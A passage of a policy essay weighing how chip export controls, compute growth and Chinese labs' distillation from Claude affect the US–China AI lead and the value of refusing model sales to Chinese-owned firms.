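Chinese laboratories seem to be closer to American ones than their hardware alone would predict. If computing grows fourfold each year, as assumed earlier, doubling the American advantage in computing power adds about six months to the lead. By the same rule, the sixfold advantage that Rhodium Group expects for 2027 without stricter enforcement would put China more than 15 months behind. The average lag up to January 2026 was less than half that, though the dates differ and the rule is crude. Distillation may explain part of the difference, as may efficient training methods, published research and the large share of American computing that goes to serving customers.

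None of these scenarios includes a limit on selling models. Even if strict enforcement doubled the hardware gap in 2027, that would not show that refusing to sell Claude to a Chinese-owned retailer had contributed.

The scenarios do affect how much model access is worth to a Chinese laboratory. Claude runs on computers that Anthropic pays for, so a laboratory short of chips could save its own for training and use Claude for programming. Strict chip controls would make that more attractive, but they would also leave the laboratory with less computing power to train on the outputs it distilled from Claude, so the overall effect is uncertain.

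Chip controls should also reduce the harm from sending ordinary customers to a Chinese provider. Serving those customers takes computers that the provider could otherwise use for research, and under strict enforcement it can't easily spend their fees on more chips. It might therefore gain customers and fall further behind. If it could rent as much American computing power as it could afford, as in Rhodium Group's other scenario, the fees would help pay for its next model.
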